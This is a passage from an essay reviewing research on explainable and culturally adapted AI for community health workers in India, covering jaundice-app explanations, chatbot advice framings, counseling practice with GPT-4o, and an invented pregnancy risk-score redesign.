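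Later versions used pink, and then circles, squares and written labels without color. One worker who saw a version without color correctly explained that the computer had got more information from the stomach, feet, chest and shoulders than from the rest of the body. Another thought the stomach mattered most because it had the biggest circle. Okolo and colleagues write in their discussion that removing color "drastically improved" understanding, but in their findings they report that only a few workers benefited. The wording and layout changed too, so even that improvement may not have come from removing color.

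The workers wanted explanations anyway, hoping to learn more about jaundice and to show parents that the app's result wasn't arbitrary. They asked which symptoms had led to the result, and many wanted training in how to read the explanations. One said to remove the explanations unless workers could understand them, and another worried that too much detail would frighten villagers. They mostly wanted an explanation of the diagnosis, while LIME and SHAP explain the model. A list of jaundice symptoms would be easier to understand, but it would be unfaithful if the model had used something else.

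Many workers trusted the app as they would a thermometer. When an explanation contradicted their own judgment, they tended to doubt themselves. The closest Hindi word to "predicted" also means "prophecy". One worker took it to mean that the result was uncertain and that a doctor would give the real diagnosis. The researchers present this as a language barrier, but her understanding was safer than that of colleagues who thought a machine could never be wrong.

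### The same advice in four voices

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025) tested whether 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan could recognize a wrong answer, which the jaundice study didn't test. The researchers made screenshots of four chatbots that gave the same health advice in different voices. One was neutral, one gave the percentage of local ASHAs who followed the advice, one told a story about a fellow ASHA, and one cited the health department's guidelines. The ASHAs first chose between two chatbots at a time. They then read four pieces of advice, some correct and some wrong, and said whether they would follow each one.

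The table combines routine and difficult questions, using counts worked out from the published percentages.

| Voice | Comparisons won | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 22 of 61 | 21 of 25 (84%) | 18 of 33 (55%) |
| What most local ASHAs do | 36 of 61 | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 29 (69%) |
| A fellow ASHA's story | 53 of 61 | 24 of 28 (86%) | 34 of 36 (94%) |
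| Health department | 11 of 61 | 35 of 39 (90%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The ASHAs liked the fellow ASHA's voice best and almost always followed its wrong advice. In interviews, they said it felt like a colleague agreeing with them. One accepted a false rule about a missed measles vaccine because another ASHA had supposedly given the same advice. The official voice reminded them of their training and made them stop and compare.

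The official chatbot may have helped because its claim was easier to check, rather than because its tone was formal. An ASHA who knows the guidelines can recognize a false statement about them, but she can't check what a colleague in another village did, and the colleague may really have done it. A friendly message that cited the real guideline might work as well, and Wadhwa and colleagues suggest combining the two, but they haven't tested this.

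The story and the guideline are both externalist reasons in Peters and Carman's sense, but their effects were nearly opposite. A designer who knew that a community favors external reasons would therefore still not know which ones are safe to give. However, the ASHAs were judging single screenshots, and they might learn to distrust a friendly chatbot after it had misled them a few times.

### How health workers explain things to families

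An ASHA also has to explain health advice to families, often when relatives disagree with it. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) studied these conversations in *We Are Tired of Explaining*, a September paper on 20 ASHAs in Rajasthan. A staff member from a partner organization handed each ASHA a phone and said a woman needed advice, but the caller was an actor. In half the calls, she played a woman who had a nine-month-old daughter and wanted contraception despite her family's objections. In the others, she played a woman with four daughters whose family wanted her to keep trying for a son.

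The ASHAs often avoided the caller's concern. They went back to the health risks of another pregnancy, denied that there was a problem, promised help without saying what it would be, or listed contraceptives with little explanation. When one caller asked how to convince her husband and mother-in-law, the ASHA repeatedly said "we will explain", then asked whether there was any other problem. Fifteen of the 20 calls left the caller to deal with the situation herself.

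The ASHAs who answered poorly didn't always lack knowledge. One ASHA twice told the caller that getting pregnant again so soon would do no harm, then correctly described the risks in her interview. A few ASHAs responded better. One offered to speak to the caller's mother-in-law, but only if the caller wanted her to.

The Mumbai chatbot's reply to the newly married woman had the same fault. Women from the callers' own region often responded in much the same way here, even though the chatbot's reply looked like the product of an individualistic model. Health training that treats every objection as a lack of information could lead both people and chatbots to reply this way. The calls are imperfect evidence of how ASHAs normally work, because ASHAs usually know the families they advise and return many times, and some seemed to think the study was a performance review.

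The researchers then let the ASHAs practice with GPT-4o, which spoke Hindi and played a reluctant client. Of the 16 who finished, 14 said something favorable about its realism or ease of use. Each tried it only once, so this doesn't show that practice improves counseling. Two ASHAs wanted to play the AI's voice to reluctant relatives, and two wanted to ask it clinical questions.

Sehgal and colleagues recommend using the AI only for practice. Its feedback should describe what happened, for example that the caller asked who would do the housework while she recovered and the trainee answered with pregnancy risks. It shouldn't supply a correct reply to memorize or count the caller's agreement as success, since she may understand the advice and still refuse. They propose paid, five-minute daily practice calls over an ordinary phone line for one or two weeks, but haven't tested this. Workload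 and data costs could matter more than the design. Nineteen of the 20 ASHAs had heard of ASHA Saheli, an existing chatbot that answers their clinical questions, but none had used it in the past month.

### Okolo's four steps

Okolo (2023), in *Towards a Praxis for Intercultural Ethics in Explainable AI*, proposes a general procedure for designing explanations. Intercultural ethics concerns how people from different cultures negotiate the rules for dealing with each other. Applied to explainable AI, it has four steps:

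1. Involve people from different backgrounds through workshops, interviews and feedback on prototypes. Developers otherwise tend to build explanations that only people with technical training can use.
2. Study what privacy, trust, fairness and accountability mean locally, together with researchers from the area. Shared phones, as in Lahore, are one example of what designers can miss.
3. Address differences in power between researchers and the community, and within the community by age, caste, gender and religion. People need a way to change the design, and they need to be able to understand the results of any audit.
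4. Test the explanations where people will use them, with the help of local organizations. Poor internet connections or unfamiliarity with AI can defeat a design that worked in a laboratory.

Each step is sensible, but Okolo doesn't compare systems built this way with others. The steps can also conflict. The second step might reveal that mothers-in-law expect to hear the results of a pregnancy check, while the third gives a reason to tell only the pregnant woman. Negotiation may not protect her if she has the least power in the household.

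Developers seem to skip much of the work of designing explanations with communities. Okolo and colleagues cite an earlier review that found only a handful of studies on explainable AI had involved end users in the Global South. Developers building for underserved communities there most often used LIME and SHAP. Even in the jaundice study, the researchers chose these two methods before any health worker saw the app.

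In *Come to us first*, Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024) studied AI partnerships from the community's side, interviewing 16 people from nonprofits, international organizations and government services about 14 projects in areas such as health and agriculture. These organizations contributed ideas and labor, but the goals of funders and technology teams often took priority. Only two projects had been deployed, although some were still under way. Interviewees wanted to help lead projects from the start instead of joining after others had set the goals. The projects weren't specifically about explanations, but a community that joins late will have little say over explanations too.

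In *Inclusive AI Design in Action*, the George Institute (2025) describes holding group discussions with health workers in two Indian states, Haryana and Telangana, before designing a pregnancy chatbot. The institute collected questions the workers often faced, including ones about caste discrimination and the preference for sons, and had clinicians from both states review the answers. Workers can speak to the chatbot in their own language and have its answers read aloud. The account gives no figures on how well they understood the answers or whether they noticed wrong ones.

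### Explanations that adapt to culture

*Culturally Adaptive Explainable LLM Assessment for Multilingual Information Disorder* (Kianimoghadam Jouneghani, 2026) proposes building cultural adaptation into the system that explains manipulated news. A language model can write a fluent explanation of why a story is misleading and still miss how it plays on local fears or events. The proposed Hybrid Intelligence Loop keeps people involved in the process. Preliminary evidence suggests that existing models don't explain manipulated news consistently across communities. This supports the need for a remedy, but the loop is an untested proposal from an ongoing study. Its success would depend heavily on who the human reviewers are, since supporters of rival parties may disagree about what counts as manipulation.

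*AI-Driven Culturally Aware Interactive Visualization* (Liang, 2026) presents a method for designing interactive graphics for users from different cultures. The method is aimed at user experience, so even a good result wouldn't show that people read explanations of AI correctly. There is some evidence that adapting graphics can help people read them. Omelchenko, Konopatska and colleagues (2025) gave Ukrainian speakers a short test of chart reading in the original English, in a direct Ukrainian translation, or in a Ukrainian version adapted to the culture. People who took the adapted version scored significantly higher than those who took the English one. But those versions differ in both language and culture, so only a comparison with the direct translation can show what the adaptation added. The test covered ordinary charts, not charts of what influenced a model.

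### Revising a pregnancy risk score

An invented example shows how these findings could shape an explanation. An ASHA visits a woman who is 30 weeks into her first pregnancy and has a bad headache and a blood pressure of 150 over 96. These are warning signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication. The ASHA enters the information into an app, which calculates her patient's risk.

Suppose the model starts from a score of −2.2 and adds 1.5 for the blood pressure, 0.6 for the headache, 0.4 for the first pregnancy and −0.1 for the woman's age. The total is 0.2, which the model converts to a probability:

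p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2)) ≈ 0.55

The first version of the explanation is a feature-importance chart with the heading "Predicted risk: 0.55" and four colored bars labeled with the contributions. An engineer could read it easily. The workers in Uttar Pradesh would probably have ignored the minus sign and the decimals, and might have thought the longest bar showed the sickest part of the body.

The designers start by replacing the English terms with the Hindi words that ASHAs use and asking several ASHAs what they take each word to mean. They avoid calling the result a diagnosis and say that a nurse or doctor must decide what is wrong.

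For workers who read little, the app speaks the explanation aloud and displays it in a few short sentences. It leaves out the color bar and the separate confidence figure, and it replaces decimals with words, such as "high risk" instead of 0.55. This loses some detail and requires clinicians to agree on where high risk begins.

The next step is to use local categories in the explanations. Health workers already carry picture cards to teach pregnant women when to seek urgent care, so the app can use the same pictures and names for danger signs. But it should give a sign as a reason only if the model used it. If the cards include blurred vision and the model has no information about it, the app should tell the user.

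Finally, the designers consider the ASHA's role. She doesn't diagnose pre-eclampsia, but she can repeat a measurement, arrange a visit to the health center and talk to the family. The revised explanation, translated from Hindi, might be:

"She is at high risk. Her blood pressure is 150 over 96 and she has a bad headache. This is also her first pregnancy. The app has not checked for blurred vision. Measure her blood pressure again and contact the nurse today. Ask her whether she wants you to talk to her family."

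ASHAs may like this version better, but the designers need to find out whether it helps them notice a wrong prediction. They could give ASHAs a set of written cases with three kinds of error:

- Someone has entered the blood pressure as 105 over 69, and the app reports a low risk. The revised explanation repeats these numbers, so the ASHA can compare them with the reading on her monitor. The chart would only display a different bar.
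- The woman has blurred vision, which the model doesn't consider. The revised explanation tells the ASHA that the app hasn't checked for it.
- The information is complete and correct, but the model gives it the wrong weight. Neither version reveals this, so these cases test whether a clear explanation makes ASHAs too trusting.

Wadhwa and colleagues provide a suitable measure, which they call calibrated trust:

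calibrated trust = P(follow | correct advice) − P(follow | wrong advice)

If ASHAs with the chart followed 80 percent of the correct predictions and 70 percent of the wrong ones, the result would be 0.10. If those with the revised explanation followed 85 and 35 percent, it would be 0.50. The designers should also report the two kinds of wrong prediction separately, because a woman sent on an unnecessary trip loses a day and pays a bus fare, while a missed case of pre-eclampsia could kill her.

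The test should randomly assign ASHAs to receive the chart, a simplified chart in plain Hindi, the full revision, or the risk level with no explanation. If the simplified chart works as well as the full revision, the improvement came from simpler wording, not from the local categories or the advice about the family.

### When adaptation goes wrong

Selling the revised app as an "Indian" version would treat a million health workers as if they were alike. Two ASHAs in the Rajasthan study preferred different sources of advice, so a version adapted only to nationality would suit at most one of them. One had 20 years' experience and wanted advice from colleagues who understood local tensions, such as rumors that Hindu nurses were making Muslim women infertile with Covid vaccines. The other was newer, hardly knew her colleagues, and found it easier to use the official guidelines.

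Letting each person choose how advice is explained is better than guessing from their nationality. An ASHA can easily decide whether she wants an explanation in Hindi or another language, as text or speech, and short or long. But the ASHAs in Rajasthan overwhelmingly chose the voice whose wrong advice they nearly always followed. It seems best to let users choose the form of an explanation, but to state in every version where the advice comes from and what the system hasn't checked.

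Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could switch voices automatically, sounding like a colleague while an ASHA explores a topic and like the health department when she is about to act. This is also untested. They acknowledge that ASHAs might stop pausing at the official voice once they got used to it. The official voice would probably also protect new ASHAs less, because they know fewer of the guidelines.

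Some problems attributed to culture may have other causes. The jaundice study had no comparison group elsewhere, and many people in Chicago or Berlin would also struggle to interpret −0.000010. Okolo and colleagues cite research in which even data scientists misused explanation tools. The link between red and danger is local knowledge, since it comes partly from public health posters, but the trouble with decimals and minus signs has more to do with schooling.

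Power could explain some of the preferences. One ASHA in Rajasthan typed 1,000 vaccine vials instead of 100, and her supervisor scolded her in front of 15 colleagues. She stopped asking him about her mistakes, and liked the friendly chatbot because it didn't judge her. She might have benefited more from a kinder supervisor than from a chatbot adapted to her culture.

Designers can fix a confusing chart without knowing why it confuses people, but the cause determines who else needs the fix. If the cause is limited schooling, removing decimals from the chart should also help people with little schooling in Germany. They would miss out if a company offered the simpler version only in India. Researchers could separate the effects of schooling and country by comparing health workers with different amounts of schooling in one district, and workers with similar schooling in different countries.

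Community control could settle questions that individual choice can't, such as whether to use the app, which errors are acceptable and when to withdraw it. As with judging generated images, someone has to decide who speaks for the community. ASHAs live in the villages they serve, but they also work for a government program that pays them for each sterilization client they counsel. A tool designed only with ASHAs could therefore suit the program better than it suits patients. None of the three studies of health workers included patients, and the only client was an actor. If designers built the pregnancy app, pregnant women should help decide who hears the result, because some may not want their families to know.
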